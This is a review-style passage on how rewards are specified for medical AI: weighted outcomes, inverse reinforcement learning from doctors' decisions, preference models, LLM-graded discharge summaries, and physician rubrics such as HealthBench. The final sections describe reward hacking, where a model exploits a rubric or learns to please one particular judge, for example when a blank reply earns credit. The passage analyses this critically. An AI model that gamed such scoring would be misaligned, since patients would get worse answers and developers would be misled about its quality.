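Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, keep the list useful by retaining a single reward. Their program for high blood pressure maximises QALYs, but offers every treatment it can include while keeping the total loss within a set limit, even if the patient always picks the worst option listed. With a limit of 0.03 QALYs, or about 11 days of healthy life, it could offer alternatives to 93.6% of some 32 million American adults with more than one suitable treatment. The worst choices lost an average of 0.0067 QALYs, or less than three days. Someone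 who hates taking pills can then act on that dislike, and nobody has to estimate how strong it is in advance. However, the 11-day figure is only as reliable as the QALY weights used to calculate it.

### Four rewards for a blood test

Blood tests in intensive care help doctors notice when a patient is getting worse, but they cost money, hurt, and can contribute to anaemia. Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt (2018), in *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units*, used the records of 6,060 admissions to learn when to order four common tests. They kept four rewards separate:

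- a point for testing when the SOFA score has just risen by 2 or more;
- a point for each type of treatment that begins in the hour after a test;
- a reward for information, which grows with the gap between the last result and the value a model now predicts;
- a cost, which is highest just after the previous test and then fades.

The program orders a test only if ordering beats waiting on all four. Applied literally, this rule would exclude nearly every test, because testing almost always costs more than not testing. Cheng and colleagues therefore allowed some leeway on cost, which acts as a weight. They adjusted it until the program ordered about as many tests as the doctors had, even though they wanted to reduce those doctors' over-testing.

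Riachi and colleagues found confounding in this design. Treatment changes a patient's SOFA score and a blood test does not, but the program neither chooses treatments nor properly accounts for them. Doctors test very ill patients often, and those patients tend to stay ill, so they warn that the program could learn to avoid frequent testing. That would happen if the reward penalised a rising score, but the published formula gives a point for a test after a rise. The bias is therefore more likely to favour testing, because tests get credit for being ordered on patients who were deteriorating anyway. The treatment reward is also confounded, since a doctor who has already decided to start dialysis will often order blood tests first.

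Riachi and colleagues also noticed that ordering tests at random scored higher in the evaluation than the doctors did. A policy that ordered each test 1% of the time seemed to gain more information than doctors who tested far more often, which makes no sense. They suspect that the model of the doctors' behaviour was poor, because most hours in the records contain no test. Using separate rewards does not fix such problems and may multiply them, since each reward needs its own estimate.

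### How clinical trials combine outcomes

Medical researchers had to combine outcomes long before anyone trained a program to choose treatments. Many heart trials use a composite endpoint, which records an event when a patient first has any of several outcomes, such as death, a heart attack or a hospital admission. This produces more events, so the trial needs fewer patients, but it counts a death the same as an admission and ignores whatever happens after the first event.

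Statisticians introduced the win ratio in 2012 to give priority to the worst outcomes. It compares every patient on the new treatment with every patient in the control group. If one patient in a pair died, or died sooner, the other wins. If deaths don't decide the winner, the two are compared on hospital admissions. The win ratio is the number of pairs the new treatment wins divided by the number it loses.

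An invented trial has 100 patients in each group. No patient is both admitted and dies, and the timing of events is ignored.

| | New drug | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Died | 6 | 4 |
| Admitted to hospital | 12 | 20 |
| Neither | 82 | 76 |

The composite endpoint favours the drug, with 18 events against 24, although more patients died on the drug. The win ratio also favours it. On deaths, the drug wins 94 × 4 = 376 pairs and loses 6 × 96 = 576. On admissions, it wins 82 × 20 = 1,640 and loses 12 × 76 = 912. The totals are 2,016 wins and 1,488 losses, a win ratio of 1.35. The win ratio compares deaths first within each pair, but deaths decide fewer than a tenth of the pairs. A rule that compared the two groups' death rates first would reject the drug.

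A designer could turn the win ratio into a reward by comparing each patient with this control group and taking the share of comparisons won minus the share lost. A patient with neither event would score 0.24, an admitted patient −0.72 and a patient who died −0.96. Admission would therefore lower the reward by 0.96, and dying instead of being admitted would lower it by only 0.24 more. Few designers would choose these weights deliberately, and because they depend on how common each event was in the control group, they would change in a hospital with fewer admissions.

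### When a small change of weight changes the treatment

All these methods use weights, so Zhao's advice to test how much the results depend on the weights applies to each of them. Zhao wants this test to be a main analysis. Zhao writes that if small changes in the reward lead to a very different policy, the study "has discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner".

ARCliDS would fail this test near its threshold. If the limit on complication risk were 0.174 instead of 0.172, the plan with 90% control would score 2.744 and beat the plan with 71% control. The choice between treatments A and B also fails the test if the designer sets the weight near 0.625. At 0.62 the program picks the treatment that 60% of patients survive, and at 0.63 it picks the one that 90% survive.

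Any weighted sum has such a switching point whenever two or more treatments can win. The two treatments score equally there, so choosing the wrong one loses almost no reward. But this assumes that the designer chose the right weights, and a patient would certainly notice the difference between a 60% and a 90% chance of living.

The test is therefore most useful when researchers compare the switching point with the range of weights that reasonable people hold. If patients' weights on survival ranged from 0.7 to 0.9, treatment A would be better for all of them and the exact weight would not matter. If they ranged from 0.5 to 0.8, researchers could not recommend either treatment to everyone, and the program should ask the patient. The vasopressin study's results lost statistical significance when its researchers gave every component equal weight. Publishing a range of weights would have given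 doctors more information than publishing one preferred set. But varying the weights cannot reveal an outcome that the designer left out, because its weight is zero in every version.

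## Inferring the reward from clinicians' decisions

A designer can try to work out which weights doctors already use instead of choosing new ones. Doctors weigh one risk against another every day, mostly without writing down how, and hospital records contain thousands of these decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to find a reward function that would explain them. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set out early methods.

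### From decisions to a reward

The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Assume that the doctors' decisions are roughly the best ones for some unknown reward.
2. Propose a reward, for example a set of weights.
3. Compute the policy that maximises it.
4. Compare that policy's choices with what the doctors did.
5. Revise the weights and repeat until the match stops improving.

The third step is ordinary reinforcement learning on old records. As Riachi and colleagues point out, each round can therefore overrate treatments that doctors rarely tried.

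The Bayesian version allows for some bad decisions. Let Q*(s, a; R) be the expected return from choosing action a in state s and then following the best policy for reward R. The method assumes that a doctor chooses a with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ*(s, a; R)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*(s, b; R))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Multiplying these probabilities over every decision in the record shows how well R explains it, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of R itself:

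P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × Πᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)

The rationality parameter α (alpha) sets how reliably doctors pick the better action. Suppose one dose is worth 1 point more than the only alternative. With α = 0 doctors choose between them at random, with α = 1 they pick the better dose 73% of the time, and with α = 5 they pick it 99% of the time.

The value of α matters when doctors disagree. If 70% of similar patients get the first dose and 30% get the second, α = 1 implies that the first is better by 0.85 points and that many doctors are making a real mistake. With α = 5 the gap is only 0.17 points, so the choice of dose hardly matters. We cannot tell from the record which reading is right, because doubling every reward and halving α leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

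The program can't check every possible reward, so it moves through them in small random steps. It always accepts a step to a more probable reward and sometimes accepts a step to a less probable one. Its estimate is the average of the rewards it visits.

### Seven weights for a ventilator

*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) applied the Bayesian method to patients on ventilators. Taking a patient off the ventilator too early can mean reinserting the breathing tube, while waiting too long brings complications and costs. Every ten minutes, the program decided whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four levels of the sedative propofol to give. The researchers trained it on 566 hospital admissions and tested it on another 141.

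With advice from clinicians at a Pennsylvania hospital, they had already chosen the seven terms of the reward. The program only had to find the weights, which add up to 1:

| Term | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| Breathing rate, heart rate and blood acidity in range | 0.26 |
| Sudden changes in those readings | 0.06 |
| Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Staying off it | 0.12 |
| Being off it with unsuitable oxygen readings or settings | 0.08 |
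| Staying on it | 0.28 |
| Going back on it | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors care most about keeping vital signs stable and avoiding extra time on the ventilator. But their printed formula adds the term for staying on the ventilator instead of subtracting it. This may be a misprint. Read literally, it would mean the largest weight rewards keeping patients on the ventilator.

They also trained policies with equal weights (about 0.14 each) and with three random sets, then counted how often each policy agreed with the doctors:

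| Weights | Ventilation | Sedation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 99.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| Equal | 99.6% | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| Random (three sets) | 34.9–45.7% | 39.1–54.1% | 14.1–23.5% |

The inferred weights did hardly any better than equal weights, although one is twice the equal weight and another is a seventh of it. For sedation, one of the random sets also did almost as well. Riachi and colleagues suggest that the terms overlap, since taking a patient off the ventilator too early disturbs the vital signs and also leads to more hours of ventilation.

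The 99.7% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because doctors seldom change a patient's ventilator status. Three days contain 432 ten-minute steps. If a patient came off the ventilator once in that time, a rule that always left the ventilator as it was would be wrong at only one step, so it would agree with the doctors 99.8% of the time without ever taking anyone off.

Agreement on sedation was also lower for patients whose treatment the researchers classed as expert (44.5%) than for those whom doctors had to intubate more than once (63.4%). Yu and colleagues say this is because experts' rewards are harder to infer. They may be right, but the method is meant to learn what experts want, so the result is still a concern.

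An outcome missing from the list gets no weight, just as when weights are chosen by hand. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, partly automated the making of this list by using a separate model to find measurements that influence mortality. The model selected blood oxygen and clotting time, which they combined with standard sepsis indicators before inferring the weights.

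### Many rewards for the same decisions

Better data would not fully solve the problem of different rewards fitting the same behaviour. A one-line proof shows how bad it can be: if every one of T steps earns the same reward c, every policy has the return c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹), so every policy is optimal, including the doctors'. (If stays vary in length, c = 0 gives the same result.)

The Bayesian method can usually reject a constant reward, because under such a reward doctors would choose at random. It cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by a term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which Ng, Harada and Russell proved does not change the optimal policy. Adding this term lowers Q* by Φ(s) for every action in state s, and that shift cancels out of the formula for the doctor's choice. Both rewards therefore give every decision the same probability, so no number of records can tell them apart.

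In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that a reward is easier to identify by observing people who pursue it with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. Two hospitals with different equipment might provide such a comparison, but only if their doctors had the same goals, which is hard to check.

The ambiguity does little harm if the program only has to copy current practice, but it matters when treatment changes. Suppose doctors sedate ventilated patients heavily. They may want to keep patients comfortable, or to keep them still so that they don't pull out their tubes, and the records fit both goals. If a new drug relieves pain without causing drowsiness, the program will favour it if rewarded for comfort, but not if rewarded for keeping patients still.

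### What else goes into a decision

*Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a 2026 simulation study, lists three assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning: clinicians act almost optimally, a coherent reward underlies their actions, and the records cover enough of their decisions. All three are questionable in hospitals. A doctor may take a patient off a ventilator because someone else needs the bed, follow a protocol that suits most patients but not this one, or order a scan for fear of a lawsuit. Inverse reinforcement learning would treat each of these decisions as evidence of what is good for the patient.

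Yu and colleagues had this problem with a simpler method they tried first, which adjusts the weights until the learned policy and the doctors produce similar averages for features such as time on the ventilator. The method never converged. They attributed this partly to the length of stays and the number of intubations, which also depend on shortages of intensive-care beds, doctors' personal preferences and the patient's situation.

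Mistaken beliefs are harder to deal with than bed shortages. Before the CAST trial, doctors kept treating extra heartbeats with drugs that increased the risk of death. A program given their prescriptions and the true death rates could make this choice optimal only with a reward that put a regular heartbeat above survival. The doctors actually wanted their patients to live, but they were wrong about the drugs.

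A good decision can also look like a mistake when the record is incomplete. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B is best for the rest. Doctors always choose correctly, but nobody records the blood pressure. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may then yield a reward function under which B is better for everyone and a quarter of the decisions are wrong.

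The method assumes that the doctors were right and estimates how much information would have to be missing for that to be true. It first infers one reward for all patients and holds it fixed. Then it finds the smallest adjustments to each patient's reward that make the decisions look nearly optimal. On intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, the shared reward matched 63.2% of decisions and the adjusted rewards matched 89.4%.

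The second figure is not very informative by itself, because the program fits the adjustments to the same decisions it then matches. Agreement also reached 90.2% when the program's only information about the patients was how much time had passed. The size of the adjustments is more informative. It averaged 13.7 with time alone and 5.6 with all the recorded measurements, so those measurements explain a good deal of what doctors do. Whether one attributes the remaining gap to missing information, error or differences of opinion depends on how far one trusts the doctors.

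### Learning from imperfect doctors

A reward that makes current practice optimal cannot lead to anything better than current practice. This limit loosens a little if the method assumes that doctors sometimes make errors. If 70% of doctors choose the better dose, a program that infers the reward from their choices can choose that dose every time. But it will copy any mistake that most doctors make.

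One response is to learn only from patients who did well, as Yu and colleagues did by excluding patients who were not successfully discharged. Riachi and colleagues warn that this leaves out many of the severe cases, where advice is most needed. It also doesn't reliably remove bad decisions. Suppose 200 patients get treatment A and 60% survive, while 100 similar patients get treatment B and 80% survive. The survivors include 120 patients who had A and 80 who had B, so a program that copies the treatment most survivors received will choose A.

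Another approach is to remove decisions that other doctors would not have made. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) inferred a reward from the records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. They calculated how much of this reward each patient's doctors had given up, discarded the worst half of the records and inferred the reward again. For sepsis, the resulting policies increased the reward significantly more for Black patients than for White patients. Bovenzi and colleagues suggest that correcting poor decisions may particularly help some groups.

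This would be important if true, but the gain is in the inferred reward, not in survival. The method also treats the consensus as correct, so in the example by Benac and colleagues, it could discard the patients with low blood pressure, whose doctors had treated them correctly. Benac and Doshi-Velez worked on both papers, which start from opposite views of doctors who disagree with the majority.

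In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) judge each decision separately instead of by whether the patient survived, because some patients survive poor decisions and others die after good ones. For sepsis, they count how many of three signs (SOFA score, lactate and blood pressure) get worse in the next four hours, and they label a decision poor if the count is above the average for similar patients. They train one policy on the poor decisions, another on the rest and a third on a mixture of both, then learn a reward that ranks the first policy lowest and the second highest.

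With this reward, the researchers estimate a death rate of 11.9%, compared with 21.4% under the doctors. The estimate comes entirely from old records and has an effective sample size of 860 out of 37,915 decisions. The reward comes largely from the researchers' rules about SOFA, lactate and blood pressure, and only partly from the doctors' decisions. Those rules would miss the delayed damage that extra fluid can do.

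Doctors' priorities may also change as a patient recovers. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) divides each record into stretches and allows the reward to vary between stretches and between decision-makers. A later version gives more weight to decisions that seem to have contributed to a good outcome and uses failed treatments as a contrast. Islam reports better results than simpler methods on three sets of patient records, although the only live trial was in a classroom. Letting the reward change partway through a stay is realistic, but it means that even more combinations of rewards could explain the same decisions.

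*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* learns from comparisons between courses of treatment, which avoids assuming that doctors act optimally. Riachi and colleagues see a more modest use for the inferred reward, as the designer's starting point. They argue that a safe policy must stay fairly close to what doctors do, so its reward should be close to theirs. Yet the ventilator study shows that quite different weights can produce nearly the same behaviour, so the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how differently their policies will behave.

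### Using past decisions as a limit

Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, let the designer propose the reward and use past decisions only to check it. A set of weights w is admissible if it passes two tests:

1/Δc ≤ V_doctors(w) / V_best(w) ≤ Δc

V_lower(w) ≥ (1 − Δe) × V_best(w)

V_doctors is the value of the doctors' policy under those weights, V_best is the estimated value of the best policy the program can find, and V_lower is a cautious lower estimate of V_best. The first test rejects a reward if the new policy seems to do far better or worse than doctors, since the designer has probably left something out. The second rejects a reward if the records contain too little data to evaluate its policy. If the proposed weights fail either test, an algorithm searches for the nearest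 admissible weights.

Prasad and colleagues tried this on 6,883 admissions of ventilated patients, with Δc = 1.8 and Δe = 0.4. If the doctors' policy is worth 10 points, the first test allows a best policy worth 15 but not one worth 20. The test needs positive values, and in a simple demonstration they ensured this by adding a constant. Adding a constant can change the result. Values of 10 and 20 fail the test, but adding 10 points to each gives 20 and 30, which pass.

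The reward penalised more than 48 hours on the ventilator, reintubation, and abnormal readings off the ventilator. Most admissible weights favoured keeping patients on the ventilator for longer, which is how Prasad and colleagues expected doctors to err. When they proposed penalising only long ventilation, with weights of (1, 0, 0), the algorithm changed the weights to (0.72, 0.14, 0.14). The new weights still mainly penalised long ventilation, but added some protection against taking patients off too early. The effective sample size for evaluating the policy rose from 8 to 14, which is still far too small to show that the policy is safe.

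Doctors' habits still influence the result, but a designer who distrusts them can raise Δc. Inferring the reward directly offers no such simple adjustment.

Once a system is making recommendations, doctors' responses to them provide another kind of evidence. An ordinary record shows what a doctor did but not which alternatives they considered. When a doctor overrides a recommendation, the record also shows an option they rejected. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using these overrides to improve the system instead of counting them as clinicians' errors. The aim is for overrides to become rarer as the recommendations come to reflect doctors' judgement, but they could also become rarer because doctors tire of contesting recommendations. And unless doctors give their reasons, an override made because no bed was available looks the same as one made for the patient's good.

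## Learning the reward from judgements of outcomes

Treatment decisions reveal what doctors want only indirectly. A designer can instead show experts the results of treatment, ask which are better, and fit a reward function to their answers. The fitted function is a learned reward model, and the argument for using one has four premises:

1. Experts cannot write their goal down as a formula.
2. They can tell which of two outcomes is better.
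3. A model fitted to such judgements also ranks new cases correctly.
4. A program that maximises the model's score gets results the experts would endorse.

The last premise can fail even if the model is accurate on everything the experts saw, because a program may find ways to score well that no expert considered. The rest of the argument depends on what experts can judge and how widely their judgements apply.

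### A price for death

In *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials* (2009), Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng trained a program to choose monthly chemotherapy doses, using 1,000 simulated patients. In their model, a higher dose shrinks the tumour but is more toxic, and both a large tumour and high toxicity make death more likely. They built the reward from scores of −60 for a death, 15 for a cure, and 5, 0 or −5 for changes in tumour size and in the patient's wellbeing. On new simulated patients, the learned policy gave a better chance of survival than any of ten fixed doses.

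These values determine how much risk of death is acceptable for a chance of cure. If we count only cures and deaths in a single month, a drug that cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% has the same expected reward as a drug that does nothing (0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 60 = 0). If the penalty for death were 120, a drug that cured everyone it did not kill would break even at a death rate of 11%. Zhao and colleagues chose a large penalty because survival is the main outcome in most late-stage trials, but that does not explain why it should be 60 rather than 120. They write that it is "unclear" how other values would change the recommended treatment. An infinite penalty would not help, because every policy with any risk of death would then have the same return, minus infinity.

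Two years later, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, called −60 "a rather arbitrary number" and used the same simulated cancer to argue for comparisons instead. They also report that Zhao's team had noticed how strongly such values influence the results, which is more than Zhao's team wrote. Their own method compares two simulated courses of treatment by three rules:

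- A course that the patient survives is better than one that the patient does not.
- If the patient dies in both, neither is better.
- If the patient survives both, one is better only if it is at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumour size.

The program learned which of four doses tends to win such comparisons. Across 200 new simulated patients, it reached a balance of toxicity and tumour size that no random mix of fixed doses could improve on.

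Nobody had to give death a numerical value. But the rules do not settle whether to accept more toxicity for a smaller tumour, and the program still has to pick a dose. It picks the one that gets the most votes from the comparisons the rules can decide. The trade-off therefore depends on details of the voting that no doctor chose, whereas a doctor could at least dispute an explicit penalty of −60 for death.

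### From comparisons to a score

Many later methods turn comparisons back into numbers, often with the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose each outcome i has a positive strength sᵢ, and the odds that a judge prefers i to j are sᵢ to sⱼ. The probability of preferring i is then sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ). Writing each strength as exp(Rᵢ) gives

P(i preferred to j) = exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

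where R is the score that the program learns. If one outcome scores 3 and another scores 1, the probability of preferring the first is 20.09 / (20.09 + 2.72), or 88%. Scores of 13 and 11 would give the same answer, because only the difference matters. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same formula for a doctor's choice between two treatments, but here it applies to results.

The gap between two outcomes' scores can also be calculated from judges' preferences. If 80% of judges prefer A to B, the gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If 80% also prefer B to C, the gaps add up to 2.77, and the model predicts that 94% will prefer A to C. A designer can test this prediction by asking the judges to compare A with C. If only 70% prefer A, no set of scores fits all three results.

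In medicine, the model's main weakness is that it treats agreement among judges as strength of preference. Suppose 99% of judges prefer a recovery without a headache to the same recovery with one, while 60% prefer survival with severe brain damage to death. The model's gaps in score are 4.60 for the first pair and 0.41 for the second. A program using these scores would give avoiding the headache eleven times as much weight as the difference between brain damage and death, although judges on both sides may think that difference enormous. The standard gamble avoids this problem by measuring how much risk a person would accept.

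A single score also cannot represent strict priorities. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) learns several rewards, ranked by priority, from people's comparisons. Its method includes a single score as a special case, and its tests include cancer treatment.

### Grading discharge summaries

Collecting thousands of comparisons from doctors is expensive. In April 2026, *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* proposed getting them from documents that doctors write anyway. In its method, CN-PR, a language model reads each patient's discharge summary, which describes the hospital stay, and grades the course of treatment:

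| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Rapid death that doctors might have prevented |
| 2 | Death after a long or largely inevitable decline |
| 3 | Survival with a very poor outcome, or a move to end-of-life care |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

The language model also rates from 0 to 1 how much the summary reveals about sepsis treatment. The researchers then pair patients with different grades and fit a reward for every 4-hour step, so that the patient with the better grade has the higher total R. For each pair, training reduces

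w × log(1 + exp(m − (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

With w = 1 and m = 0, this is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability. In CN-PR, w is the gap between the two patients' grades, multiplied by both relevance ratings, and the margin m grows with the gap. For example, a pair of patients with grades 5 and 2 and relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16.

The study covered 25,370 intensive-care stays in Boston. Three clinicians graded 150 of the summaries themselves. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the language model scored 0.910 against the clinicians, who scored 0.917 against each other. This measure penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so near misses lower the score only slightly, and whether the patient died is the easiest fact to get right. Two clinicians gave exactly the same grade 74% of the time, and the language model matched a clinician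 72% of the time. So clinicians agree very well about large differences in outcome but much less about small ones. They also agreed less about relevance (0.684), even though the relevance ratings change the weight of every pair.

The researchers compared the learned reward with three common alternatives. The table shows the rank correlation, from −1 to 1, between patients' total rewards and their outcomes. Organ-support-free days are days in the first week that a patient spends alive without vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis.

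| Reward | Organ-support-free days | Death in hospital | Discharge destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | 0.48 | −0.57 | 0.59 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.64 | 0.41 |
| SOFA and lactate, plus survival | 0.30 | −0.63 | 0.40 |
| Early-warning score, plus survival | 0.22 | −0.48 | 0.41 |
| CN-PR with shuffled grades | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

The survival reward tracks death more closely because it is based only on survival, but CN-PR still comes close. With about 15% of patients dying, even a reward that differed for every patient and ranked every survivor above every death would reach a correlation of only about −0.62. The match with discharge destination is less impressive than it looks, because the grading instructions explain how to interpret the destination, so a patient who goes home is likely to get a good grade for that reason alone.

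The researchers also trained a policy on each reward and compared its doses with the doctors'. When the doctors' doses were one standard deviation further from the CN-PR policy, patients had 0.84 fewer organ-support-free days, compared with 0.62 fewer for the survival policy. The odds of death were about 62% higher with distance from the CN-PR policy and 65% higher with distance from the survival policy. Among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, the differences in organ-support-free days were smaller, but the difference was again larger for CN-PR (0.59) than for the survival policy (0.52).

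These are associations, as the researchers say, and part of the pattern comes from how the measures are defined. Vasopressors count as organ support, so patients who receive a lot of them have fewer support-free days by definition. These patients are also furthest from any policy that usually recommends small doses, as in the comparisons by Gottesman and colleagues. The CN-PR study did not test a policy of never treating anyone, which would have helped to show how large this effect is. It did test a policy of random doses. Distance from that policy had no link with death in Boston, but in Amsterdam each standard deviation of distance was associated with 27% higher odds of death.

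### What the grading instructions decide

The case for learned rewards depends on experts comparing outcomes. In CN-PR, a language model instead follows written instructions to grade each case separately, and the researchers derive the comparisons between patients from the grades. Someone therefore still had to write down the goal, in words instead of a formula.

That wording includes debatable choices. A prolonged death gets a better grade than a rapid one, apparently because doctors might have prevented the rapid death. That ranking makes sense in a review of the hospital's work, but many patients and relatives would prefer the shorter death. The margin also treats every one-point gap alike, so training requires as much separation between a rapid death and a prolonged one as between a prolonged death and survival.

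The grade for a death also depends on how ill the patient was beforehand. Metastatic cancer or frailty counts towards a 2 instead of a 1, whatever the treatment achieved. Rhee's stroke rewards had the same fault.

The study scores hospice care in two conflicting ways, neither of which depends on what the patient wanted. A decision to stop escalating treatment "strongly favors" a 3, so a dying patient who reaches a hospice in time gets a better grade than one who dies on the ward. But the study's measure of discharge destination gives hospice a zero, the same as death in hospital.

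In the 2026 *Evidence Ladder* review, Zhao writes that learning rewards from preferences "does not remove the normative choice", and asks designers to make every part of a reward traceable to what someone said they wanted. CN-PR does fairly well by this standard. The researchers published the full instructions, so a critic can find the line about prolonged deaths and object to it, which would not be possible with a set of comparisons whose judges gave no reasons.

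### New patients and untried treatments

CN-PR offers some evidence that a learned reward carries over to new patients. A version fitted to the Boston records and applied in Amsterdam without further training correlated at 0.74 with organ-support-free days and at −0.69 with death. These correlations were stronger than in Boston, but so were those of the other rewards, so the increase probably reflects differences between the two groups of patients.

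A program that chooses treatments also needs the reward to be right about doses that similar patients did not receive, but a grade shows only how a patient did after the treatment they got. In patients with mild organ failure, the learned reward is lower for higher doses of either drug. That may be because the drugs do such patients more harm than good, or because the patients who received high doses were sicker in ways the records don't show. More grades of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because a judge who sees that one patient did better than another still does not know why.

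The last stage of the method can also reverse the judges' ranking. Before training the policy, the researchers pass each step's reward through the function tanh, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. As they point out, this preserves the order of rewards for single steps, but it can change the order of the totals. Suppose one patient's steps are worth 3 and 0, and another's are worth 1 and 1. The first patient has the higher total, 3 to 2. After tanh, with no other rescaling, the totals are about 1.00 and 1.52, so the second patient's is higher. The researchers do not report how often this happens.

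### Checklists for medical answers

With medical chatbots, the outcome to judge is usually a written reply. Experts can write down their goal for these replies if they do it for one conversation at a time. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers, contains 5,000 realistic conversations. For each one, physicians wrote a rubric, a list of what a reply should or should not contain. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the 262 physicians had practised in 60 countries. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese counterpart to HealthBench, reports that the physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation.

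Each criterion has a positive or negative number of points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, and a grader marks it as met or not met. An invented rubric for someone with sudden chest pain might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Advises calling an ambulance | 10 |
| Asks about breathlessness and other symptoms | 5 |
| Uses plain language | 3 |
| Suggests waiting to see a doctor tomorrow | −8 |

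The score is the sum of the points for every criterion met, divided by the total positive points available. A reply that advises calling an ambulance in plain language scores 13/18, or 0.72. A reply that meets all four criteria, including the one with negative points, scores 10/18, or 0.56.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a second scoring method, which gives credit for each bad item avoided. The two replies would then score 21/26 (0.81) and 18/26 (0.69). But a blank reply, which scores zero under the original rule, would score 8/26 (0.31) because it contains none of the bad items.

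To turn a rubric into a reward, a second language model acts as the judge and checks each criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had the model in training write 16 replies to each question. The judge scored them, and training made replies with above-average scores more likely. With w as the weight of a criterion and c as 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not, the simplest version of the reward is

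r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

The weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. As with other weighted sums, meeting several lesser criteria can outweigh missing an essential one. Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind, plus a second important one. A reply that misses only the essential criterion scores 2.6/3.6, or 0.72, while one that misses only the two important ones scores 2.2/3.6, or 0.61.

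Gunjal and colleagues got better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark out of 10. This removes the need to set weights by hand, but the trade-offs then happen inside a language model, where nobody can inspect them. The table shows HealthBench scores on 1,000 conversations kept out of training, for models they trained with different rewards.

| Basis of the judge's mark | HealthBench score |
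|---|---|
| The reply alone | 23.9% |
| The reply and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric by a language model, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric by a language model, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric by physicians | 34.8% |

Rubrics written by physicians did no better than those written by a language model that had a good answer to work from. This helps developers who cannot afford to hire 262 physicians, but experts are still needed, since having a reference answer improved results by almost four percentage points. Gunjal and colleagues used the same language model as the judge in training and in their evaluations, so some of the gain may come from learning to score well with that particular judge.

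Several papers build on this approach. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains directly on the physicians' rubrics for 4,000 of the HealthBench conversations and tests on the other 1,000. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) first trains a model briefly on the format of good answers, then uses rubric rewards to train it on questions about the heart.

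*ConRub-Med* (2026) avoids the cost of physicians by having three language models propose criteria separately and keeping only those that all three support. Two medical experts, who did not know which method produced which criteria, rated the results as more clinically relevant than those from a single model. The filter probably removes a lot of nonsense, but it would also remove a warning about a rare danger if only one model proposed it.

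*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the assigned points with a method from educational testing. The method treats criteria as exam questions and estimates the overall quality that best explains which criteria a reply meets. A criterion counts for more if it sharply separates good replies from poor ones. Across four sets of tasks, one of them medical, the average score was 1.7 points higher than with ordinary training. The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality. That seems doubtful in medicine, where a thorough and well-written reply can contain a fatal dose. If nearly every reply avoids the fatal dose, that criterion reveals little about overall quality, and a physician's decision to give it the most points no longer has any effect.

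All these methods depend on the judge. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that judges often give high marks for a criterion when the reply lacks the required information. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies what happens when a model in training exploits its rubric.

### Where doctors disagree

HealthBench also provides the best evidence on how consistent medical judges are. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, usually two for each case. The physicians disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, so the physicians disagreed only about a third less often than chance.

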